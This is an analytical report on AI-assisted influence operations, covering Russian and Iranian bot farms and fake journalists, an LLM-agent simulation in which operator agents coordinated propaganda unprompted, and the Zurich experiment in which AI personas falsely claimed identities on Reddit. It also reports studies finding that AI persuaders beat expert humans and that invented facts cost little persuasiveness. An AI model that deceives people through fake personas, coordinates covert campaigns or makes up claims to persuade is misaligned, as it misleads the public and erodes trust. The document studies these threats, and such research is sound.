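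The farm had three kinds of account. Some had full profiles with AI-generated photographs and political biographies, and these were the main accounts used to spread messages. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked existing posts. The third kind used data collected by a web crawler, with no AI-made material, and gained followers through constant activity. The FBI considered this third kind the most legitimate-looking.

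The Justice Department called the bot farm "AI-enhanced", which is fair, but much of its software, Meliorator, was ordinary automation with a database behind it. All four posts that prosecutors quote as examples were videos, three of them showing President Putin. One, from a supposed Minneapolis resident, shared Putin's view that parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania were "gifts" from Russian forces. In these examples, AI helped create the fake American personas, but the message was standard Russian state propaganda.

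The operators had registered the accounts with email addresses at two domains they had bought from an American provider. These domains linked the accounts to one another and were something investigators could seize. X had already suspended many of the accounts by then, and it suspended the rest. The case is good evidence that the Russian state was willing to pay for such a system. It is not evidence about the system's influence, because the department released no figures for views or followers. Meliorator worked only on X, although its code also mentioned Facebook and Instagram.

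### Alethea's network, 2025

By 2025 an operator could have an AI model reword the same opinion for every account. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 X accounts that did this, mostly in support of President Trump's second administration. Alethea, which sells tools for detecting online manipulation, took the name from "copypasta", internet slang for text that people copy and paste unchanged. Identical posts are easy to match, but these varied. Dozens of replies praised Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, in different sentences that repeated the words "honest" and "transparent".

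The accounts posted only replies to news outlets and influencers, usually within 5 to 15 minutes and sometimes within one, so that the replies appeared under posts that already had readers. Many introduced themselves first, for example as a proud Arizona Republican. Together they posted about 390 times a day, or roughly once per account. The Internet Research Agency's leaked targets were about five tweets a day per account, so this operator did not use the model to post more.

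The accounts also took inconsistent positions. About 140 of them praised Attorney General Pam Bondi in May and June 2025 for promising to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. After the Justice Department announced on 7 July that it would not release a "client list", some of the accounts defended the decision and others attacked Bondi and Trump. One account both praised and condemned the television presenter Rachel Maddow.

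Alethea's explanation is that the models echoed whatever was popular online. A reply-writing system with no memory would do this, particularly if it tended to agree with the post it was answering. Another possibility is that the operator had several customers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy suspect this of a different set of X accounts, which posted both for and against China in the same period and resembled a Chinese operation that OpenAI had exposed. Both explanations could be true, and Alethea did not identify who ran the network it studied.

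Alethea found the network through careless account management and mistakes in the posts. The operator had created most of the accounts in batches on a few days, some shared a profile picture, and nearly all were quiet at weekends. Several posts used the hashtag #Trump2021. One account posted what looked like an AI error message, which Alethea reproduced word for word with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not on every attempt. When Alethea asked Gemini where the message came from, it named Google, but this adds little evidence because chatbots can't reliably identify who wrote a text.

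X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation. Alethea gives no view counts for the network, so its reach is unknown. A reply under a famous person's post could be seen by thousands of people or almost no one, depending on its position in the thread.

### One prompt, six accounts

Comparing these networks can't show whether AI text attracts readers, because the accounts, topics and years all differ. "Fish Food", a case OpenAI published in February 2026, comes closer. It works as a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher varied one thing while leaving another much the same.

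OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user of these accounts wrote batches of short English comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. Some of the Telegram accounts quoted each other, which made one user's comments look like a conversation. OpenAI could not establish how the comments got from the user to the X and Telegram accounts.

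The user once asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Their views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, on an account with more than 600,000 followers.

The same model wrote the text on the same subject at the same moment, so the writing can hardly explain such a wide gap in views. Most of the gap comes from the difference in followers. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers but got about 2,600 times as many views, perhaps because X's ranking system favours posts that do well early on.

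The sample is only six tweets, and they were not identical. OpenAI counted followers on 26 January 2026, so its figures may not match those on the day of each tweet. As the company that sells the model, it also has some interest in finding that the model made little difference. The result still fits the Takaichi campaign and the trade in Amazon reviews, where the accounts also mattered more than the text.

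### The forecast of AI swarms

Many researchers expect this to change. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) sets out the case. Its 22 authors include Menczer, who helped find fox8, and the journalist Maria Ressa. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can operate across platforms.

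None of the networks described so far meets that definition. The accounts Alethea identified varied their wording and mostly served one cause, but they contradicted themselves and showed little sign of memory. Meliorator's accounts had lasting identities, but its operators chose their actions.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that human-run operations were limited by staff costs, speed and the number of variations they could try. They cite the Internet Research Agency, which reached a narrow audience on Twitter. They say a swarm of AI agents could map a social network, find communities that might be receptive, and join them with personas suited to each. It could test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. It could also stay for years at almost no cost and slowly change what a community considers normal.

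They worry most about false consensus. People reasonably treat agreement among many independent observers as evidence, but a hundred personas with one operator provide no more evidence than one. They expect the harms to depend on how platforms rank posts and whether platforms reward engagement over authenticity.

Whether this forecast is right depends on what limits an operation. Swarms can make up for a shortage of labour, but more and better text helps much less if the operation lacks an audience, as the Internet Research Agency's record and the six Fish Food tweets suggest. The best argument for the forecast is that agents can build an audience over time. An agent that spends two years being helpful in a local forum will gain some trust there without buying followers, and no troll farm could afford to pay people to do that in ten thousand forums.

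### The 50-agent simulation

Schroeder and colleagues expect the agents in a swarm to coordinate. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested this in a simulated social network with 50 accounts, all run by language models. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these agreed with the campaign.

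The researchers tried three versions. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to look at their results, and each proposed ideas that a separate agent combined into a shared strategy. Each version ran three times, for 50 rounds.

| Measure | Goal only | Knew their teammates | Planned together |
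|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity between operators' posts (ordinary users: 0.61–0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Diversity of the audience (higher is more varied) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

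Agents given a list of their teammates coordinated nearly as much as agents that held regular meetings. One agent explained that it wanted to repost a message because several teammates already had, and another repost would make it more visible. Nobody had told the agents to do this, but they came up with the same tactics that human troll farms use. They were already supporting each other heavily in the first version, probably because they could easily recognise one another by a hashtag nobody else knew.

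The simulation is good evidence that language models can run accounts that support one another without a script. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the researchers later repeated it with 500 agents and got consistent results. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that this is "not a future threat" because it is already technically possible, which seems right as far as coordination goes.

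The simulation is much weaker evidence about persuasion. Its ordinary users were language models too, and one account in five belonged to the campaign, a share no operator could reach on X as a whole. The researchers point out that using the hashtag did not mean agreeing with it. Better coordination brought more re-shares but not a more varied audience, a problem the Internet Research Agency also had. The operators' posts also resembled each other far more than ordinary users' posts did, a pattern platforms can search for.

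### What observers have counted

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The company, which analyses influence campaigns, trained machine-learning models to identify the accounts and compared 2024, 2025 and 2026. The number of accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. If operators had used AI mainly to produce more, the number of posts should have risen sharply.

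The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. The median number of languages per pro-Russian account rose from two to six, probably through AI translation. Both groups posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian accounts went silent for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep.

Two Six Technologies interprets this as a move from quantity to quality. That may be right, but X's removals could also explain part of the pattern. Two Six counts only accounts that persist over time, so if X got better at deleting crude, fast-posting accounts, the remaining accounts would look slower and more human even if no operator had changed anything.

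Few people responded to the fake accounts in any year. A typical account got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year, each with tens of thousands of followers, were exceptions. They averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, though some of those reactions came from other fake accounts. These accounts also wrote much of the material that the rest passed on. In 2026, 72% of their posts were original, compared with 10% across the whole group.

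Estimates of the number of fake accounts depend heavily on which accounts are included. Two Six Technologies counts only accounts that at least sometimes post openly pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material. It leaves out accounts made to push a single story and "deep cover" accounts that discuss only another country's politics. Fox Business reported that X announced 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in August 2026, at least 18 times Two Six's highest figure for China. X's total would include a fake American account that complains about electricity bills and never mentions China, but Two Six's would not.

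Its models had an average precision of 86%, so about one flagged account in seven was probably a mistake. Their average recall was 83%, so they missed about one in six of the fake accounts. But recall can only be measured against fake accounts that somebody has already recognised, so the figures leave out any new kind of account that also fools human experts.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine campaigns up to November 2025 and found bad grammar, stiff synthetic newsreaders, and profile pictures that still had the AI tool's watermark. CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes published its AI prompts inside the articles. A Chinese network that disguised stories from the state broadcaster CGTN left the CGTN logo on some of the pictures. Few real people engaged with any of the nine campaigns, and Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that the forecasts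 of sophisticated AI campaigns had been "largely overstated".

Two of their examples make that conclusion less certain. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-Chinese YouTube channels, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount this because the videos drew few genuine comments, but plenty of people watch videos without commenting. The French government's agency for monitoring foreign digital interference also judged that CopyCop had already become very visible, even though its posts drew little response.

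The more basic problem is that all nine campaigns had been caught. Careless operators get caught more often, so a collection of exposed campaigns makes the average operator look less skilled than he is. Fox8 was discovered only because its accounts posted an AI model's refusals. A hidden network whose posts reached millions would probably have attracted journalists, so the low reach figures are unlikely to be badly wrong about viral campaigns. But a persona that had quietly won the trust of 200 people in one forum would go unnoticed, and Schroeder and colleagues expect accounts of this kind. Some operators already put their effort into a few believable figures. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes invented journalists and a fake think tank.

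Two Six Technologies saw no wide use of AI agents to open accounts, and suggested that operators lacked the skill or that X's defences were good enough to prevent it. In September 2026, however, *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, described groups linked to Iran, China and Israel that had used agents to open accounts, post and coordinate with limited human input. If the report is right, the automated part of the forecast has begun to come true, at a scale of thousands of accounts, though this does not show whether real people listened to them.

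## Invented experts, journalists and think tanks, 2025–2026

The fake accounts on X came in hundreds or thousands, and almost none of them had readers. An operator can instead build a few false identities good enough to convince an editor, an employee or a government official. Nimmo, who had by then moved from Meta to OpenAI, said in a May 2024 NPR story carried by Michigan Public that AI can generate content, but an operator who cannot get it in front of people "in a way that seems credible" will struggle. Publication in a real newspaper makes an article look credible to that newspaper's readers.

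On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts behind what it calls "false front" operations. Operators in Iran invented journalists for "Bogus Bylines", and operators in Russia ran a research centre for "Dark Clark".

### Bogus Bylines

In September 2026 the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, printed a column on what the war with Iran would cost Americans. Its author, Ervin B. Hoskins, was supposedly an American freelance writer. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), he was one of seven invented authors, most of them posing as Americans. One, Noah Lamington, claimed to live in New Zealand.

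The operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked how well it met an outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested changes, which the operators approved, and then wrote a covering email to the editor. It also wrote the biography of another persona, Michael Harrison, and OpenAI's image generator made the portrait of Hoskins that the Star printed. People chose the outlets and gave several of the authors social media profiles, so that an editor who searched for their names would find some. It is unclear who wrote the first drafts. OpenAI says its model refined long articles, while press reports often call the articles AI-generated.

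OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. The pace picked up in March 2026, after the war between Iran, Israel and the United States began. Many of the articles criticised the war's effect on Americans, as plenty of real Americans do. Mina points out that readers were misled about who was making the argument, whether or not it was sound.

OpenAI put the number of outlets at roughly a dozen. Сизов (2026), drawing on the Washington Post's reporting, reports at least 20 in the Ukrainian article *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*. The two may have counted republished pieces differently. Middle East Monitor, a British site that supports the Palestinian cause, ran at least 21 of the articles.

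The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI placed the comments at level 2 of the Breakout Scale and the articles at level 4, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The same people produced both with the same model, so the text can't explain much of the gap, as with the six "Fish Food" tweets. The articles ran in outlets that already had audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

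The gap in persuasion may be much smaller. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the articles often drew few comments or reactions, and most of a page's followers never see any one article on it. The same caution applies to OpenAI's report that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. If reach is measured by the scale, this is partly true by definition, because level 4 means getting into the mainstream media.

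### Why editors were easier to fool

David Adlerstein, who publishes the Star, got the Hoskins column from PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon that had sent the paper material for years. He seldom prints its columns because his readers are mostly conservative, but this one struck him as thoughtful and did not attack President Trump harshly. He saw no need to check who Hoskins was because he knew PeaceVoice, but PeaceVoice had not checked either and had not discovered the deception.

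Meta had removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August, the month before the column ran. Its investigators can see where an account logs in and which other accounts it resembles. An editor gets an email with a name and some text, and ChatGPT is good at writing the text. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write English that felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The location information on Hoskins's social media accounts pointed to Iran, but an editor would have had to suspect him before checking it, and a quick search would have turned up profiles and earlier articles that seemed to confirm his biography.

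Anyone can post on X, but a new account starts with no audience. A newspaper turns most people away but gives everyone it accepts the same readers, so an operator who gets past one editor once gains an audience that a network of fake accounts may never reach. The published article also helps with the next pitch. A few published articles give a persona a track record, similar to the purchase history on the old accounts that Amazon sellers buy, but the operator gets it just by sending some emails.

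Not all of the 100 articles were approved by an editor. The Hoskins articles on Daily Kos, a large liberal American site, appeared in its community section, where members publish without prior review. Others were republished copies. The number of editors who accepted a pitch is therefore well below 100. Nobody has published a count of rejections, and a few dozen acceptances would be less impressive if they took a thousand pitches.

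Larger publications have also been fooled. In 2025 Business Insider and Wired withdrew articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a writer who probably did not exist. It remains unclear who was behind the byline.

After OpenAI contacted it, PeaceVoice tightened its ban on AI-written submissions. The ban doesn't address the larger problem, which was the false identity. A fluent English speaker in Tehran could have sent the same column under the same name without using AI, and an honest contributor may use a chatbot to fix their grammar. A short video call would help check a contributor's identity, at least until operators can fake that too, but an editor who runs free opinion columns may not think it worth the time. Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos removed the articles and said they were reviewing their procedures. Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, said that its members already accused each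 other of being bots just for disagreeing, and that an operation like this makes the problem worse.

### Dark Clark

The Social Research Center described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Mia Clark, a persona run by people in Russia, hired its researchers, paid them and told them what to work on. OpenAI believes the researchers did not know this and worked in good faith. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research.

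OpenAI concluded that the Russian operators controlled the centre because they used ChatGPT to write about its wage scales and whom to hire and fire. They used the model mainly for office work of this kind, such as translating and editing documents and preparing reports for a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign material, but *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) mentions fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings as exceptions.

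Most of the campaign tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of it aimed at domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Three incidents got a public response:

- In Ecuador, the fact-checkers at Lupa Media reported in March 2026 on a TikTok video that falsely accused the government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The operators also spread a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.
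- In Bolivia, during protests in May, they released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial.
- In Peru, also in May, they said they had emailed schools in the name of Lima's education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Stories about the events appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some carried a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

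OpenAI rated Dark Clark at level 5, the first operation it has disrupted at that level. Level 5 is for operations whose material is repeated by celebrities or politicians, so the Polish politician's reaction probably weighed heavily in the rating. In Peru, the operators got real schools, reporters and a politician to act on one forged instruction, and little of this needed AI.

The operators do not seem to have needed the research centre, the most elaborate part of the operation, for any of these incidents. They relied on forged emails and recordings, while the centre's staff wrote about India. They may have been building a reputation to use later, or they may have wanted a respectable way to hire people in the region. The centre might also have been a project that looked good in a report to Moscow.

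### Checking OpenAI's account

OpenAI warns that the operators' reports may not be accurate, because they claimed credit for things they had not done. They also claimed responsibility for two stunts in Argentina that others had linked to Politology, a Russian influence organisation. One was a false story that President Javier Milei had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and the other was graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Either the operators falsely claimed these stunts, or they belonged to Politology.

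Politology grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the Internet Research Agency. According to leaked documents that the journalism group Forbidden Stories published in February 2026, Russia's foreign intelligence service has taken it over. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. OpenAI could not determine whether they were members of Politology or competitors.

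OpenAI sees only what people type into its own products. In July 2026 the investigative group INPACT found invoices showing that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for its work in the Central African Republic. Nobody has connected those accounts to Dark Clark, but an operator who splits work between two companies leaves each with only part of the evidence. OpenAI's report may include little campaign material because little existed, or because the operators made it elsewhere.

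OpenAI also rates its own cases. It later found that the media partnerships behind its level 3 rating of Newstop Africa were probably fictional. Dark Clark's rating has better support because the denial from Bolivia, the fact-check in Ecuador and the press stories about Peru are all public. But outsiders cannot check whether the same people caused all three. They have to rely on OpenAI's reading of private chats, which include boasts that OpenAI itself considers unreliable. Dark Clark's rating would probably drop if the Peruvian claim turned out to be one of those boasts.

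The Iranian case is easier to check in principle because articles have bylines, but Antoniuk notes that OpenAI identified none of the outlets. Reporters have named a few, including the Star, Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos. Readers of the others may never learn that a columnist was invented unless the outlet tells them.

### Borrowed names

Operators can also attach real people's names to fake organizations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed "expert community" in Israel whose website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The site credited an article on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science.

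The operators did most of the work without ChatGPT. They registered the institute's website in February 2025, copied its articles and invented a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good. One report called Germany's previous government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light", evidently because nobody had checked a machine translation. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts and comments promoting the site and to draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI found the institute by tracing those posts.

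The Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but the typical post got few views. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of level 3. The institute had famous names and a respectable website but, unlike the Iranian freelancers, mostly promoted itself through its own accounts. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine whether they knew about the Russians.

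OpenAI's February 2026 report describes two smaller cases. "No Bell" used a single invented expert, Manuel Godsin, as its front, and his work appeared on African news sites. "Trolling Stone", a campaign for hire in Argentina, instead set posting quotas, as the Internet Research Agency had done for its staff a decade earlier. Both used AI-generated content, so having a language model did not push operators towards either approach.

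In an Iranian case that Anthropic described in September 2026, an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing, as Mina recounts. The operator then used the results in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, did not know they were dealing with an impersonation. Such conversations would rank near the bottom of the Breakout Scale, but they may be more dangerous than a column in a Florida weekly because these people trusted the activist and may have shared information with the impersonator.

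### The AI pundits

Between May and June 2026, Graphika found more than 150 channels and accounts on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and other sites where AI-generated presenters posed as experts on world affairs and finance. More than 140 other YouTube channels carried deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of real people, including the television presenter Rachel Maddow. Sadek and Turner (2026), in *Pundit by Prompt*, report that viewers subscribed, left comments and asked the presenters questions, although YouTube labelled most of the videos as AI-generated or altered. They saw no such labels on the other platforms.

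The presenters were AI-generated, but the role people played is much less clear, since Graphika could not identify the operators or confirm that the channels belonged to one network. The same faces, video templates and topics recur across the channels, which suggests shared tools. One presenter appeared on so many channels, 154 in all, that viewers turned him into a meme. A shared face is still weak evidence of a common owner, because anyone might copy a template that earns money.

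Much of the commentary was factual, and it often criticized the West and praised China. A sponsor could be behind this, or the video producers may have noticed that these themes get views. Sadek and Turner think money may explain at least some of the channels, particularly those that discuss gold and silver. Some operators deleted a channel's old videos and started again with a different subject or face, much as spammers reuse old accounts.

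YouTube had removed more than 200 of the channels by the time Graphika published its findings in July. If the operators only wanted advertising income, the videos are closer to spam than to astroturfing, and there is no hidden sponsor. Even so, these presenters drew replies from their audience, unlike most of the covert networks on X, and many of those viewers on YouTube were shown a label saying the expert was artificial.

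## The University of Zurich's AI accounts on Reddit, 2024–2025

Most of the AI-run accounts on X had almost no readers, so they are poor evidence on whether a fake persona can change someone's mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested this on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. They had no sponsor and no cause to promote, but like astroturfing operators they used dozens of fake accounts, invented life stories and comments written by language models. They did not tell the people they argued with about the experiment.

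The accounts posted in r/ChangeMyView, a forum of nearly four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" (∆) to the comment that persuaded them. The forum bans bots and undisclosed AI text.

### How the accounts worked

The researchers described their method in a draft without their names on it, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they later withdrew. Their software handled each new post in five steps:

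1. An AI model discarded posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023, because the language models' training data might not cover it.
2. The software assigned the post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and readability.
3. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies.
4. Another model compared the replies in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
5. One of the fake accounts posted the winner after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours.

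In the "generic" condition, the models received only the post. In the "personalised" condition, a separate model estimated the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and passed these estimates to the models writing the reply. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o further trained on comments that had won deltas.

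The researchers said they read every comment before posting it, to check that it was harmless. They falsely told the profiling model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The team started with 34 accounts. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from other users. The other 13 together kept posting about 10 to 15 comments a day. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments.

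### The invented identities

One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and described what had happened to him at 15. Another argued against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A fourth argued against a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate mother.

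Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. About 43% claimed an identity in the first person, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model does not have. These percentages are approximate, because Jaidka and Ahmed used another language model to sort the comments and checked its work only on samples. The accounts claimed authority in nearly every comment, whereas earlier research had found that most human comments on the forum made no such claims. The finding that 93% of the comments disagreed with the other person is less informative, because the forum's rules require every direct reply to a post to challenge it.

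### The delta rates

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval | Frequent users with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

The profiling, which caused much of the later anger, made almost no measurable difference. With about 160 posts in each condition, personalised and generic replies differed by about two deltas. The model trained on successful human comments did about half as well as the others.

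The human baseline includes every direct reply to a post, even hurried and late ones, and counts a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion that followed. It therefore compares the best of 16 AI drafts with the average human reply. That average is bound to be low, because posters award few deltas however good the replies are. *ChangeMyView* posts from 2013 to 2015 averaged 50 comments and 0.57 deltas, according to figures in *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments. The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison, with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The AI still did very well. The researchers also checked whether its success came from replying quickly and found that it did not.

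The selection of posts matters more. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. A poster who deletes a post has probably lost interest and is unlikely to award anyone a delta. The draft does not state whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts. If it doesn't, the AI had an unfair advantage. The 478 posts produced about 70 deltas, assuming the three conditions were of similar size. If the other 583 had produced none, the rate would be 70 / 1,061, or 6.6%. The Decoder's total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments gives 7.7%. On these figures, the AI's rate was two or three times that of the average human comment, compared with the "three and six times" in the draft.

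A delta can also reflect only modest persuasion. People who post in ChangeMyView accept in advance that they may be wrong, and they can award a delta for a single good point without giving up their opinion. In the draft's example, a poster who thought some teachers should earn more thanked a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored. Nobody followed up with the posters a month later to see whether any change of opinion had lasted.

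Outsiders cannot settle these questions because the researchers never published the study or its data. The released comments are not labeled by model or condition, so nobody else can recalculate the table. The researchers also did not vary the false identities at random. A claim to have survived a rape might win deltas that the same argument would not win alone, or it might make no difference. The experiment is decent evidence that AI-written comments can do well in a debating forum, but it cannot show how much the personas contributed.

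### Four months without suspicion

According to the draft, forum users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. The researchers took this as a sign that AI-powered botnets could blend into online communities.

Reddit's systems did much better than its users, catching 21 of the 34 accounts. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the company said it had detected many of them. Users may have suspected more than they said, because the forum discourages members from accusing one another. When the moderators announced the experiment in CMV Mod Team (2025), *META*, they had to explain that discussing the fake accounts would not break the forum's Rule 3.

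The 13 surviving accounts were also hard to spot because they did not act together. Each posted about once a day in a forum that receives about 7,000 posts and comments daily. The 1,532 released comments are spread over 1,515 discussions, so two of the accounts almost never appeared in the same one, and they had no common message. Accounts in an influence operation have to push the same message, and they usually like or share each other's posts, which readers and platforms can notice. The experiment therefore shows that readers do not recognise a single AI persona by its writing, but a campaign of such personas would be easier to find.

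### Disclosure and its consequences

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and apologised for breaking the forum's rules. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and asked it to advise against publication. They also objected that the team had switched to personalised arguments without going back to its ethics committee, which had reviewed "values based arguments".

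The committee gave the project's leader a formal warning but said it had no power to stop publication. It also defended the research, judging the risks minimal and the insights important. The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. He also promised better detection of inauthentic content, and Reddit later adopted a policy on human verification.

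By 30 April the researchers had decided not to publish. The university promised a stricter review process that would involve online communities before an experiment began. The researchers said the committee that reviewed the study had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. But according to the university, the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow all of the platform's rules.

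### The ethical dispute

The main objection is that the researchers experimented on people who had not agreed to take part. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University pointed to harm to the community, since users who now suspect they are talking to bots may stop taking part. This problem extends well beyond the forum.

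The researchers replied that the question could not be answered any other way. Earlier studies paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, while the targets of a real operation do not know this. The researchers also argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that people in this forum ask for arguments against their views anyway.

The moderators answered that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without deceiving anyone. That method can measure how good an AI argument looks beside a human one, but not how a poster would respond to it, so it does not fully replace a live experiment. The researchers' claim that consent was impossible is also too strong. Later studies obtained consent for conversations that might be persuasive and still concealed whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Their volunteers were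 paid, which is the weakness the Zurich team wanted to avoid, but the team could at least have asked the moderators. The moderators say they would have refused, which explains why the researchers did not ask but does not justify it. The experiment also did not need an AI to pose as a rape survivor, since a model can argue without claiming to be anyone.

### AI against skilled persuaders

A series of controlled experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 avoided most of the problems with the delta. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold text conversations with a persuader, without telling them whether it was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. A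 control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They included four world champions and chose the topics themselves. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

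The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, so an operator who doesn't care about the truth would lose little persuasiveness by letting a model invent facts.

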